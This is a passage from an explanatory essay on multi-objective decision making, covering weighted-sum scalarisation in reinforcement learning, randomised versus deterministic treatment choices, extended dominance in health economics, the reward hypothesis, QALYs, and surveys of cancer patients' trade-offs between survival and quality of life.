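*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) repeated the comparison with standard software, tuned settings and ten trials per method. It used 11 weight settings, 400,000 training steps and a discount factor of 0.9. It also tested Pareto Q-learning, which stores sets of undominated value vectors and needs no weights.

| Method | Treasures found | Hypervolume |
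| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

Hypervolume is the area of the graph that a set of policies dominates, measured from a fixed corner. The weighted sum gets 97% of the possible area with only the two extreme treasures, so a method can have a high hypervolume without finding the compromises.

With Shah and Jeewa's discount factor, the Pareto front has nine points, and Pareto Q-learning found all of them. Shah and Jeewa write that it missed one of ten solutions, the treasure worth 24, but that treasure is not on the front. After discounting, it has a value of 6.78 and a time penalty of 7.46, while the treasure worth 16 has a higher value (6.89) and a lower penalty (6.13).

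The Chebyshev learner did poorly for two reasons. The first is that the set of weights was too coarse. Even software that minimised the score exactly, with the same 11 settings and reference point, would find only five treasures, worth 1, 5, 16, 50 and 124. The second is that the learner often failed to minimise the score. Besides the two extremes, it usually settled on the treasure worth 3, and in some runs on the one worth 2 or 74, though none of these three has the best score at any of the 11 settings. Like the forgetful taxi, the learner scores only future rewards, so its later choices need not match the plan that was best at the start. Shah and Jeewa also saw both weight-based learners find solutions during training and then lose them.

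In their second task, the Chebyshev learner did worse than weighted sums. An agent moves through four rooms collecting three kinds of shapes, each with its own objective. With 64 weight settings, weighted sums found 12 undominated solutions with a hypervolume of 71, and the Chebyshev learner found 9 with a hypervolume of 49. The true front is unknown, and the task was too large for Pareto Q-learning. Because the agent collects shapes along the way, a learner that ignores the shapes it already has may be at a particular disadvantage here, but Shah and Jeewa did not test this explanation.

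Röpke and colleagues give their learners the reward accumulated so far as an input, and get much better results on Deep Sea Treasure. They ran each method five times and measured how far the worst-covered point on the front was from the nearest policy found. This distance was zero in every run for two of the three versions of IPRO, and averaged 5.2 and 28.6 for the two methods based on weights. Pareto Conditioned Networks, a method designed for deterministic processes, also found the whole front and generally needed less experience, because it learns many policies at once.

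On Minecart, a mining task with random events and a front designed to have no dents, the weight-based methods came closest by the same measure, with a distance of 0.42. The three versions of IPRO had distances from 0.54 to 1.11. On a robot-arm task with four objectives and a mostly convex front, the best version of IPRO had a distance of 2.8, against 8.5 for the better of the two weight-based methods. So on convex or mostly convex fronts, a method that can find solutions in dents sometimes does worse than the weight-based methods, but not always.

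## Whether a patient's treatment may be left to chance

Whether weights are adequate for the three regimens depends on whether the doctor may toss a coin between A and C. If so, the toss dominates B. If not, B stays on the Pareto front, but no choice of weights selects it. People who agree on the mathematics can therefore disagree about using weights because they disagree about whether a patient's treatment may be left to chance.

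Researchers who study multi-objective decisions have mostly dealt with this question in a sentence or two. Roijers and colleagues see no reason to exclude stochastic policies in most applications, but think it may be inappropriate to decide a patient's treatment by flipping a coin. Hayes and colleagues say, without citing a survey of patients, that patients would probably object to having their medicines chosen at random.

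Hayes and colleagues say more about a reservoir, where they would reject any policy with some chance of opening the dam gates and emptying it, however good the policy's other results, because that would flood the nearby town. The problem is the flood rather than the randomness, since a policy that never randomises but keeps the water so high that storms flood the town equally often would be just as bad. With the regimens, the coin can lead only to outcomes that A or C could lead to on its own, so an objection to the coin needs some other basis.

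### Before and after the draw

One objection to choosing a treatment by coin toss is that a patient who wants a compromise never gets one. Before the toss, the patient has a 60% chance of surviving and a 55% chance of avoiding severe side effects. After it, those chances are either 80% and 20%, respectively, or 40% and 90%, depending on which treatment was selected.

When the coin lands, treatment hasn't started and B is still available. The 60% chance of survival on B also disappears eventually, as all such chances do, but only once the illness has run its course.

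Suppose the patient scores each option by the lower of its two percentages. Before the toss, the coin scores 55 and B scores 50, so the patient agrees to the toss. Afterwards, the patient is assigned either A, which scores 20, or C, which scores 40. B still scores 50, so the patient will want to switch to it either way. If the doctor always agrees, every patient ends up on B and the toss has no effect. If the doctor refuses, the patient gets a treatment that is worse than B by the patient's own standard.

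This problem affects every patient who has a reason to want the coin toss. Under a weighted sum, the toss's score is halfway between those of A and C, so it can't beat both. Only a patient with a nonlinear score can prefer the toss to both regimens, and that patient will want to toss again whichever regimen comes up.

A defender of mixing can answer that the patient should agree before the toss to accept its result. This is consistent, since at that point the patient would rather be bound by the result than have B. But patients can normally refuse a treatment at any time, so a doctor would find it hard to hold them to the agreement.

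### Trials and unknown outcomes

Doctors already allocate treatments at random in clinical trials. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, notes that medical ethics permits this only under clinical equipoise, when nobody knows in advance whether one treatment is better. Trials are informative because similar patients get different treatments.

This justification doesn't apply to the three regimens. Their odds are known, so a trial would teach the doctor nothing. The difficulty is deciding how to weigh survival against side effects. A patient whose survival weight is exactly 7/11 has no reason to prefer a coin toss to taking A, even though A and C are equally good at that weight and the tie might look like equipoise.

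There is also a case for dividing patients between treatments when the purpose is not to learn which one works. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everyone and kills all who go untreated. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which, and that taking both is fatal. A health agency must treat everybody at once. If it gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, exactly half survive.

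Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for giving everyone the same treatment or for splitting people between the two treatments. Unlike an individual, a community can hedge by splitting. If each treatment is equally likely to be the one that works, every person has a 50% chance of surviving under either policy, but splitting protects the community from losing everyone. The case for splitting is stronger if people fall ill in two waves, because the first wave can show which treatment works in time for the second.

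*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) uses a similar approach to measure what a planner loses when laws or norms require the same treatment for everyone. It measures regret, the welfare lost by not giving everyone the better treatment. Suppose a new drug could save anywhere from 10 fewer to 30 more patients per hundred than the old one. Under the paper's rule, the planner should give the new drug to 75% of patients. If the drug saves 30 more, the 25% who didn't get it account for a loss of 7.5 patients per hundred. If it saves 10 fewer, the 75% who got it account for the same loss. Giving everyone the new drug risks a loss of 10 per hundred, and giving everyone the old one risks a loss of 30.

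Both examples depend on ignorance about what the treatments do. In the standard analysis that Manski describes, a clinician who knows the odds and has a single measure of patient welfare gives all similar patients the treatment with the highest average welfare. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, discusses whether to keep a patient at risk of illness under surveillance or to treat aggressively, a choice much like the one between C and A. He says that the best choice depends on how the harm from illness compares with the harm from side effects. A clinician who has put numbers on these harms does not need to choose at random.

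### What a hospital would gain

A health service may be accountable for total outcomes rather than for each patient's odds. Suppose a hospital with 700 patients uses the earlier mixture that lets half of them avoid severe side effects, giving A to 400 patients and C to 300. On average, about 20 more patients survive than if everyone got B.

The two groups fare very differently, however:

| Group | Survivors under the mixture | Survivors if on B | Escape under the mixture | Escape if on B |
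| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 patients on A | 320 | 240 | 80 | 200 |
| 300 patients on C | 120 | 180 | 270 | 150 |
| All 700 | 440 | 420 | 350 | 350 |

There are 20 extra survivors overall because 80 more patients survive in one group and 60 fewer in the other. Someone who judges the hospital by its totals will see an improvement. But a patient on C who mainly wanted to live now has a chance of survival 20 percentage points lower, and the better chance of avoiding side effects may be little comfort.

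If patients want different treatments, the hospital might not need a draw. If 400 ask for A and the other 300 ask for C, the hospital gets the same totals as with a draw, and all the patients get the regimen they asked for. The conflict remains if many patients want B.

### Extended dominance

Health economists have a standard rule that would eliminate B. When they compare the costs and benefits of treatments, they discard one if a mixture of two others would be cheaper and more effective. They call this extended dominance, and a trial report, *Self management, joint protection and exercises in hand osteoarthritis*, gives essentially this definition. Here is an invented case:

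| Treatment | Cost per patient | Extra years of life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10,000 | 1 |
| Middle | $20,000 | 2 |
| Advanced | $30,000 | 4 |

A hospital with 100 patients and $2 million can give everyone Middle, for a total of 200 extra years. For the same money it can give Basic to 50 patients and Advanced to the other 50, for a total of 250, so the analyst discards Middle.

Analysts usually apply the rule by comparing ratios. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Sequential Treatment of Patients with Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* describes the procedure, which it uses to compare sequences of leukaemia drugs. The analyst lists the treatments in order of cost and removes any that are dominated outright. The analyst then compares each remaining treatment with the one before it and divides the extra cost by the extra benefit. A treatment drops out if its ratio is higher than that of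 a more effective one. Moving from Basic to Middle costs $10,000 for each extra year, and moving from Middle to Advanced costs $5,000, so Middle drops out.

B fails the same test if we use severe side effects in place of cost. Going from C to B adds 2 points of side effects for each point of survival gained, while going from B to A adds 1.5. These are the two slopes that earlier ruled out a supporting line through B.

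The rule assumes that a hospital can divide its patients between treatments, and that the cost and benefit per patient don't depend on how many receive each one. Elbasha and Messonnier argue in *Cost-effectiveness analysis and health care resource allocation* that health programmes often violate the second assumption, known as constant returns. Suppose Advanced requires a machine that costs $1.5 million, plus $15,000 per patient. For 100 patients, the average cost is still $30,000. But treating 50 patients costs $2.25 million, which is over the budget even before the cost of Basic for the others. No mixture of Basic and Advanced is affordable, so Middle is the best the hospital can do.

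*Opportunity cost and social values in health care resource allocation* (Paulden, 2016) simulated a health system to find the best threshold for deciding whether a new treatment is worth its cost. The threshold followed connected straight lines when treatments were divisible and had constant returns, but was a step function when they were indivisible. In much the same way, the front for the three regimens is a straight line if the doctor may assign them at random and a set of separate points otherwise.

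An analyst can also wrongly discard a treatment because of a mixture that the hospital will never use. If the hospital in the example has to give everyone the same treatment, it can afford Basic or Middle but not Advanced. If the analyst has removed Middle, everyone gets Basic, and the total falls from 200 extra years to 100.

Removing Middle does no harm if the hospital is willing to mix treatments. It also does no harm if the hospital values each year of life at a fixed price and can afford whichever treatment is best at that price. Middle is better than Basic only if a year is worth over $10,000, and better than Advanced only if a year is worth under $5,000. Using a fixed price means ranking treatments by a weighted sum of costs and benefits, so no price selects Middle for the same reason that no weights select B.

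### Equal treatment of similar patients

Cantor (1994), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis, Extended Dominance, and Ethics*, objected that such a mixture does not give everyone equal care. Using an invented case with three diagnostic strategies, he showed how to calculate all the mixtures that dominate the discarded option. He also defined a "coefficient of inequity", the smallest share of the population that would have to receive an inferior strategy if a mixture replaced the discarded one. In the example with Basic, Middle and Advanced, the coefficient is one half, since a smaller share on Basic would exceed the budget.

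To dominate B, a mixture has to give C to at least 3/7 of patients. These patients have a lower chance of surviving but a much better chance of avoiding severe side effects, so whether they have lost out depends on what they wanted. The objection is therefore weaker here than in the case of a limited budget, where a patient on Basic gets a shorter life and the money saved pays for somebody else's treatment.

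Tossing a coin treats similar patients equally in one sense, because they all have the same chance of each regimen. Manski calls this equal treatment *ex ante*, and contrasts it with equal treatment *ex post*, in which they all receive the same thing. Democracies usually insist on equal treatment *ex post*. For example, Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax. But Americans also accept random tax audits, random calls for jury service and a lottery for green cards, and they had a draft lottery during the Vietnam War.

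These examples show that people don't always object to a draw. But the alternative to random jury service is to call up everyone, which would be absurd, whereas doctors could avoid a coin toss between A and C by giving everyone B, which is only slightly worse on average.

Banning chance doesn't guarantee that similar patients get the same treatment, either. Suppose the hospital gives A to patients born on odd dates and C to those born on even dates. If the date of birth is part of the patient's recorded state, this policy is deterministic, and its average results match those of a nearly fair coin. Few people who object to the coin would be happy with this rule. It may even be less fair, since a patient born on an even date never had a chance of getting A. So people may object less to the randomness than to a choice of treatment that has nothing to do with the patient's illness or wishes.

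Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, asked people to choose between two screening tests for colon cancer. At the same total cost, a health service could save 1,000 lives by offering the weaker test to everyone, or 1,100 by offering the better test to half the population. Among prospective jurors, 56% chose the weaker test for everyone, as did 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision making. Most who chose it gave equity as their reason. Fewer thought that testing only half the population was politically unworkable, or that 100 more lives were too small a gain to justify it.

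If the service drew lots for the better test, each person's chance of being saved would be 10% higher than if everyone got the weaker test, but many participants still preferred equal access. This gives some indirect support to Hayes and colleagues' guess that patients would object to a random choice of medicine. However, the question was about rationing a test that half the population would not get, whereas under the coin toss every patient gets either A or C. Patients who join randomised trials do accept random allocation, but they do so when doctors don't know which treatment is better.

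### Alternating and sequencing treatments

A single patient could avoid the draw by alternating between the two treatments. White's example, in which an agent alternates between two actions, works because each reward adds to the total and the agent always returns to the same state. Some chronic illnesses come close to meeting both requirements. Suppose one painkiller gives good relief but causes drowsiness, and another gives less relief but causes little drowsiness. If neither has lasting effects, a patient who alternates between them gets roughly the average of their relief and drowsiness.

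Irreversible harm changes the arithmetic. Suppose an intensive drug carries a 1% risk of death and a 10% risk of permanent nerve damage in each month of treatment. A mild drug carries a 5% risk of death and no risk of nerve damage. An intermediate drug carries the average of these monthly risks, 3% and 5%. If the risks in one month don't depend on earlier treatment, the results after a year are:

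| Treatment for 12 months | Survive | Avoid nerve damage, if they survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive drug | 88.6% | 28.2% |
| Mild drug | 54.0% | 100% |
| One coin toss at the start | 71.3% | 64.1% |
| Alternating every month | 69.2% | 53.1% |
| Intermediate drug | 69.4% | 54.0% |

(For the coin toss, the last column is the plain average of the two drugs' figures. Counting only the patients who actually survive the year lowers it to 55.4%.)

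The coin toss beats the intermediate drug on both measures, but alternation falls slightly short of it on both. To survive the year a patient must survive every month, so the monthly chances multiply. Six months on each drug therefore gives the geometric mean of the two yearly survival rates, which is lower than the ordinary average unless the rates are equal. The same applies to the chance of avoiding nerve damage.

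The effects of one treatment can also persist into the next. In the earlier example with two cycles of chemotherapy, patients who got one cycle of each drug had worse survival and worse side effects than patients on B. Some treatments, such as surgery to remove an organ, can't be alternated at all. And a patient who has to choose once, before the disease spreads, can't make up for that choice in a later round.

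A doctor can instead let the order of treatments depend on how the patient responds, for example by starting with the mild drug and switching to the intensive one if the tumour grows. This needs no coin toss and makes use of the patient's response, so it may do better than any mixture of A and C, but it may do worse if the tumour has become untreatable by the time the doctor switches. Such a sequence is a fourth regimen, and the doctor can't work out its odds by averaging those of A and C.

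## Whether utility belongs to each patient's outcome or to the average

Most of the scores so far use a regimen's two percentages. But each patient on B either lives or dies, with or without severe side effects. A designer can apply a nonlinear score to a regimen's average results or to each patient's outcome, and the two methods can rank the regimens differently.

### Two orders of averaging

Let R be the list of total rewards that one patient ends up with, and f the score. Then

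utility of the average = f( E[R] )

average of the utilities = E[ f(R) ]

Researchers in multi-objective learning use "scalarised expected returns" (SER) for the utility of the average outcome and "expected scalarised returns" (ESR) for the average utility of individual patients' outcomes. For a weighted sum the two are equal, because the weighted sum of the averages is the average of the weighted sums.

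The two approaches give different rankings when the score is the lower of a regimen's two results. Applied to the averages, this score ranks a fair coin toss between A and C first, then B, C and A. Applied to a single patient, it is 1 if the patient survives and avoids severe side effects, and 0 otherwise, so its average is the proportion of patients who do both. If survival and side effects are independent within each regimen, that proportion is 36% on C, 30% on B, 26% under the coin toss and 16% on A. C therefore moves from third place to first, and the toss drops to third.

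Because this score is concave, the average of the utilities can't exceed the utility of the average. Peng and colleagues point out that a policy can be optimal when judged by the utility of its average outcome, yet have an average utility of zero, if it does well on one objective or the other but never on both in the same run. For example, a treatment might save half its patients, all with severe side effects, while the other half die without any. On average, 50% survive and 50% avoid severe side effects, but no patient does both.

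According to Hayes and colleagues, whether to apply the utility function before or after averaging depends on how people use the policy. A commuter with a relaxed employer can judge a route by its average travel time, because early days make up for late ones. A commuter who is fined for every late arrival has to judge each day separately. Hayes and colleagues liken medical treatment to the second case, since a patient may have only one chance to choose a treatment and cares about the result of that choice.

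This seems right for the patient. It is less clear for a hospital, which may have good reasons to watch its averages, such as a limited number of intensive care beds.

### The regimens, outcome by outcome

If survival and side effects are independent within each regimen, 100 patients fare as follows:

| | Alive without severe side effects | Alive with severe side effects | Dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
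| A | 16 | 64 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 36 | 4 | 60 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 26 | 34 | 40 |

Suppose that a patient scores the first outcome as 1, the second as u and death as 0. A patient with u = 0.3 would be indifferent between surviving with severe side effects and a gamble with a 30% chance of surviving without them and a 70% chance of death. The expected utilities are

A: 0.16 + 0.64u

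B: 0.30 + 0.30u

C: 0.36 + 0.04u

Coin toss: 0.26 + 0.34u

B beats C when u is above 3/13 (about 0.23) and beats A when u is below 7/17 (about 0.41), so it is the best regimen for anyone whose u is between those values. At u = 0.3, B scores 0.39, C 0.372, the toss 0.362 and A 0.352.

B also beats the coin toss for every u below 1, although both save 60 patients in 100 and more patients avoid severe side effects under the toss. Of the 60 survivors, 34 have severe side effects under the toss and 30 on B. The toss does better on side effects overall only because 29 patients in 100 die without severe ones, against 20 on B. Most of those 29 come from C, where 54 patients in 100 die without severe side effects and still count as successes on the second objective.

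As with a weighted sum, a patient with this kind of score never has a reason to toss the coin, so the earlier problem of patients wanting to toss again doesn't arise. A hospital that adds up its patients' utilities has no reason to toss it either. It would give the same regimen to everyone with the same u, unless two regimens tied.

These results assume that survival and side effects are independent. If frail patients are more likely both to die and to have severe side effects, more of the survivors will be free of them. At the upper limits mentioned earlier (20% on A, 50% on B and 40% on C), B is best for every u below 0.6. In the least favourable case, only 0% on A, 10% on B and 30% on C survive without severe side effects. Then B is never best, and the coin toss beats it for every u below 1. Each treatment's rates of survival and severe side effects are the same in all these cases, so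 a doctor who knows only those rates can't tell whether B is a good choice.

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* notes that seriously ill patients find it very hard to state an exact utility function in advance, and recommends showing them a list of options instead. If the patient's utility depends on individual outcomes, the list has to show how often each combination of outcomes occurs. The Pareto front of the averages isn't enough, because it would omit B if the doctor could also offer the coin toss. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet defined the right kind of list for this case.

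### A single reward that is not a weighted sum

Ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise the patient's score. The designer gives a reward of 1, u or 0 at the end of treatment, and with u = 0.3 the software chooses B without randomisation. So a single-number reward can lead the software to choose B, even though no weighted sum of the two objectives can.

To see the difference, let s be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if not, and let e be 1 if the patient escapes severe side effects and 0 if not. The two scores are

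weighted sum: ws + (1 − w)e

patient's score: us + (1 − u)se

The patient's score contains the product se, so avoiding severe side effects counts only if the patient survives. Under the weighted sum, a patient who dies without severe side effects still scores 1 − w.

So some scalar reward selects B here, even though no weights do. Silver, Vamplew and their colleagues argued about whether a scalar reward is enough, and a concave region in the front doesn't settle that by itself.

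Weights can work again if the designer changes the second objective from "escapes severe side effects" to "survives without severe side effects". The original front was non-convex because the old objective also counted patients who died without severe side effects. With the new objective, regimens A, B and C have the values (80, 16), (60, 30) and (40, 36). The midpoint between A and C is (60, 26), so B now lies above the line joining them. A weight of u on survival and 1 − u on the new objective gives exactly the patient's score.

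In a longer course of treatment, the value of surviving depends on whether the patient has already had severe side effects. The software has to include that fact in the state, but it can do so with one yes-or-no entry instead of the full record of accumulated rewards that nonlinear scores often require.

### What a single reward requires of preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a single reward can represent. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything that the agent observes and does. The preferences have to satisfy five axioms, four of which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

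- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

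These four axioms guarantee a utility for each complete history. A designer could then define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility, but that amount might depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, lets the reward depend only on the latest step. It requires that putting the same step before two possible futures may weaken the preference between them only by a factor γ that depends on the step alone.

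Bowling and colleagues express the strength of a preference without numbers. If someone is indifferent between a fair coin toss over A and D and a fair coin toss over B and C, then A is better than B by as much as C is better than D.

They proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount factor γ for each step t such that

value of t followed by h = r(t) + γ(t) × value of h

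for every history h, with more valuable distributions preferred.

The patient's score fits this formula. Suppose the patient first either has severe side effects or doesn't, and then survives or dies. Survival earns a reward of 1. Severe side effects earn a reward of 0 but discount later rewards by a factor of u, so survival after them is worth only u. Under a weighted sum, severe side effects would instead subtract a fixed amount and leave the value of surviving unchanged.

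Several preferences from earlier sections break the axioms. A patient who gives survival strict priority violates continuity. This patient prefers surviving without severe side effects to surviving with them, and prefers either to death. But the patient would choose certain survival with severe side effects over any gamble between the best outcome and death, however small the risk of death. The preference reverses only when that risk reaches zero, so no level of risk makes the patient indifferent. Bowling and colleagues cite 1953 work by Melvin Hausner, who dropped continuity and obtained utilities with several dimensions instead of one.

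Scoring each option by the lower of its two average percentages violates independence. This rule ranks C (40) above A (20). Under independence, C should then also rank above a coin toss between A and C, because choosing C or the toss changes only what the patient gets if the coin comes up A. But the rule ranks the toss above C, with a score of 55.

A floor on an average violates both axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this with a small decision process, and the regimens illustrate it too. Under the earlier floor, escape must be at least 50%, and options that meet the floor are ranked by survival. B ranks above A because A fails the floor. If each is mixed equally with C, the mixture with B has 50% survival and 70% escape, while the mixture with A has 60% survival and 55% escape. Both mixtures meet the floor, so the one with A ranks higher, which violates independence.

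Ranking treatments with this floor violates continuity. The best mixture under the floor gives A with probability 4/7 and C otherwise. It just meets the floor and has better survival than B, so it ranks above B, which ranks above A. Continuity requires that some extra chance of A make the mixture exactly as good as B, but any extra chance makes it fail the floor and rank below B.

A preference that breaks an axiom can still be reasonable. A hospital with a limited number of beds has a practical reason to set a minimum for an average. It is harder to see why one patient, who will experience only one outcome, should care about equalising two averages. The completeness axiom is also open to doubt, since a person may be unable to compare two outcomes, which is different from being indifferent between them.

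Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that vector rewards can express preferences that a scalar reward can't, but say that such preferences violate at least one axiom. Someone who thinks a scalar reward can't express a patient's preferences should therefore be able to say which axiom those preferences violate.

### When a weighted sum is right

Decision theorists call the condition for adding up separate scores additive independence. Attributes are additively independent if a person's preferences depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels, and not on which levels occur together. This holds exactly when the utility is a sum of functions, one for each attribute. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) surveys this condition and related ideas, and draws on Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

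In their example, being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. One gamble gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance, for an expected utility of 2. Another gives a 50% chance of both and a 50% chance of neither, for an expected utility of 2.5. Both gambles give a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but someone with these utilities prefers the second. A sum of separate scores for health and wealth cannot represent that preference.

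A similar pair of gambles tests whether a patient's preferences fit a weighted sum:

- a 50% chance of surviving without severe side effects, and otherwise dying with them
- a 50% chance of surviving with severe side effects, and otherwise dying without them

One gamble gives a patient a 50% chance of surviving without severe side effects and a 50% chance of dying with them. A second gives a 50% chance of surviving with severe side effects and a 50% chance of dying without them. Both offer a 50% chance of survival and a 50% chance of escaping severe side effects, so every weighted sum of those two probabilities ranks them equally. If the patient's outcome is instead scored as 1 for survival without severe side effects, u for survival with them, and 0 for death, the first gamble is worth 0.5 and the second 0.5u. Anyone who cares about severe side effects only while alive therefore prefers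 the first gamble, unless u is 1.

Whether additive independence is plausible depends on the side effects. Permanent nerve damage matters only to patients who survive. Months of severe nausea are bad for patients who later die as well as for those who recover, so subtracting a fixed amount of utility for them may be reasonable. If a patient's utility is additive, the dent at B is harmless. No weights give B the highest weighted sum, so B is not the best choice for any such patient, and the software should pass over it.

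For measures such as life years, a weighted sum of averages requires utility to be linear in the measure, as well as additive independence. Additive independence alone allows the utility of life years to be any function, such as one that flattens out. For yes-or-no outcomes such as survival, utility is automatically linear.

A weaker condition, utility independence, allows the attributes' utilities to be multiplied. An attribute is utility independent of the others if a person's preferences between gambles on it don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Health and wealth in the example meet this condition, since the person always wants a higher chance of each.

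Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, showed how to reduce the number of independence checks. Suppose the attributes are life years, pain and mobility. If preferences over gambles on life years and pain don't depend on mobility, and preferences over gambles on pain and mobility don't depend on life years, then every single attribute and every pair is utility independent of the rest. Two checks therefore establish all six conditions, and the utility must be either additive or multiplicative.

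### Why quality-adjusted life years multiply

Health economists usually measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). If a person spends T years in a constant state of health Q and then dies, the number of QALYs is

U(Q, T) = V(Q) × T

where V(Q) is the quality of that state, with full health at 1. Ten years at a quality of 0.7 count as seven QALYs. The patient's score for the three regimens has the same form, with the same number of years for every survivor, none for those who die, and u as the quality of life with severe side effects.

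The usual derivation of QALYs builds on *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* (Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein, 1980), which came out of work on coronary artery disease and chronic kidney disease. The choice of treatment for these diseases may depend on how a patient trades length of life against health. The derivation has three conditions. Length and quality of life must be utility independent of each other. The proportion of their remaining years that people would give up for better health must not depend on how many years they have left. People must also be risk neutral about life years, so that a coin toss between 2 and 10 years is as good as 6 years for certain.

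Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, found a shorter route. If a person is risk neutral about life years in every state of health, the utility of T years in state Q must be a straight line:

U(Q, T) = C(Q) + V(Q) × T

With zero years to live, all states of health are equally good, so C(Q) is the same number for every Q. Subtracting that constant from all utilities changes no preferences and leaves V(Q) × T. Health and time are multiplied because good health is worth nothing to someone with no time to live. A score that added a fixed bonus for good health would give that bonus even to people with no years left.

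Bleichrodt and colleagues also showed that the first two of the three usual conditions follow from risk neutrality and the condition about zero years. A critic of QALYs should therefore challenge risk neutrality, since studies generally find that people are risk averse about life years. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that QALYs are at best an approximation, for use when people don't depart too far from risk neutrality. Giving later years less weight makes the model more realistic, because someone who is risk neutral about discounted years is risk averse about actual ones.

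### What patients would trade

Patients with cancer of the larynx face a choice between length and quality of life. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, considered a stage at which removing the larynx gave about 60% survival at three years but took away normal speech. Radiation preserved a normal or nearly normal voice, but three-year survival was only 30 to 40%. They interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 managers and executives, and estimated that about 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices.

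As a rough check, if three-year survival is the whole outcome and u is the value of surviving without normal speech, surgery scores 0.6u and radiation scores between 0.3 and 0.4. Radiation is therefore better only if u is below a threshold between 0.5 and 0.67. Most of the volunteers seem to have valued life without normal speech above that threshold.

In *Speech and Survival*, a letter to the journal, Wise, Fried and colleagues objected that none of the volunteers had the disease. *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* nevertheless reports the same proportion among patients, 20% of whom would accept a shorter life to preserve their voice or their earlier quality of life. It also reports that 46% of health care providers thought their patients would accept such a trade. A doctor who sets the weights on a patient's behalf could therefore easily get them wrong.

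In *Trade-Off Between Survival and Laryngeal Preservation in Advanced Laryngeal Cancer*, Laccourreye, Malinvaud and colleagues (2012) surveyed 309 people at an ear, nose and throat clinic in France. They found that 62.5% would give up some chance of cure to keep their larynx, with amounts ranging from 5% to 100% and averaging 33%. Another 24.6% refused any trade, and 12.9% couldn't decide. The higher proportion of traders is consistent with the results of McNeil and colleagues, who asked about one large loss of survival, because this survey counted people who would accept a loss of any size.

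The people who refused may give survival strict priority, which would violate continuity. But the smallest trade anyone reported was 5%, and someone who would accept a loss of 1% might well have answered no. The undecided may lack complete preferences, or may just have needed more time.

A patient who ranks cure first may still give up a little of it for a large gain elsewhere. *The impact of patient preference in the treatment algorithm* lists a study of 131 patients with head and neck cancer, 75% of whom ranked cure first. *Could Primary Chemoradiotherapy in T2 Glottic Cancers Yield Results Comparable to Primary* cites a review of 20 studies in which cure and survival consistently had the highest priority. However, in a choice experiment on oesophageal cancer described in *Post-Neoadjuvant Surveillance and Surgery as Needed Compared with Post-Neoadjuvant Surgery on Principle*, patients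 were willing to trade 16% in the probability of surviving five years to avoid surgery.

Thomsen, Trigui and colleagues (2026), in *Living longer or living better*, surveyed survivors of head and neck cancer in Germany. Of 202 people, 53.0% favoured quality of life, 21.8% favoured length of life and 25.2% had no clear preference. Older people were more likely to favour quality. But 123 of the 202 mostly or completely agreed that they would accept a treatment that was hard to bear for even a 1% better chance of living longer, so at least 28 people agreed with this and were also classed as favouring quality of life. General statements like these are a poor basis for setting weights or u.

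Some studies do estimate numbers like u. *Chemoradiotherapy but Not Radiotherapy Alone for Larynx Preservation in T3* gives average values from work by Hamilton, on a scale where higher is better:

| Treatment | Good functional result | Poor functional result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemotherapy with radiation | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Removal of the larynx | 0.56 | 0.32 |

These values depend much more on how well patients function after treatment than on which treatment they had. If we use them as u in the invented example and assume independence, the values for good results favour A and those for poor results favour B. So the range in which B is best includes values that patients have given for some outcomes. The comparison is rough, because Hamilton asked people to trade years of life, while u in the example comes from a gamble between life and death. The two methods agree if people are risk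 neutral about life years, which they generally aren't.

Side effects also differ in importance, so a single category for severe ones may be too crude. Upton, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, asked 151 treated patients at three American centres to make 15 choices between hypothetical treatments. Swallowing accounted for 25.7% of the weight in their choices, lifespan for 21.5%, the chance of cure for 14.0% and voice for 9.2%. In an earlier survey of healthy people, voice ranked second, after lifespan. Upton and colleagues caution against comparing the two surveys directly, and note that theirs could not include patients who had died of the disease.

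A designer couldn't simply copy these percentages as weights, because each one depends on the range of levels in the survey, which offered losses of up to 20 years of life but no chance of cure below 50%. The analysis also scores each level of each attribute separately, so the percentages can't show whether swallowing matters less to people with fewer years left. A more direct test of additive independence would be to have patients choose between the two gambles with equal chances of survival and escape. If patients consistently preferred one of them, no weighted sum of those two objectives would fit their preferences.

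## What is known about the shape of treatment trade-offs

Non-convex regions of the Pareto front matter to doctors only if real treatments have them, and three invented regimens can't show whether they do. Radiotherapy is a good place to start, because a doctor can vary the dose almost continuously and standard curves describe its effects.

### Radiation dose

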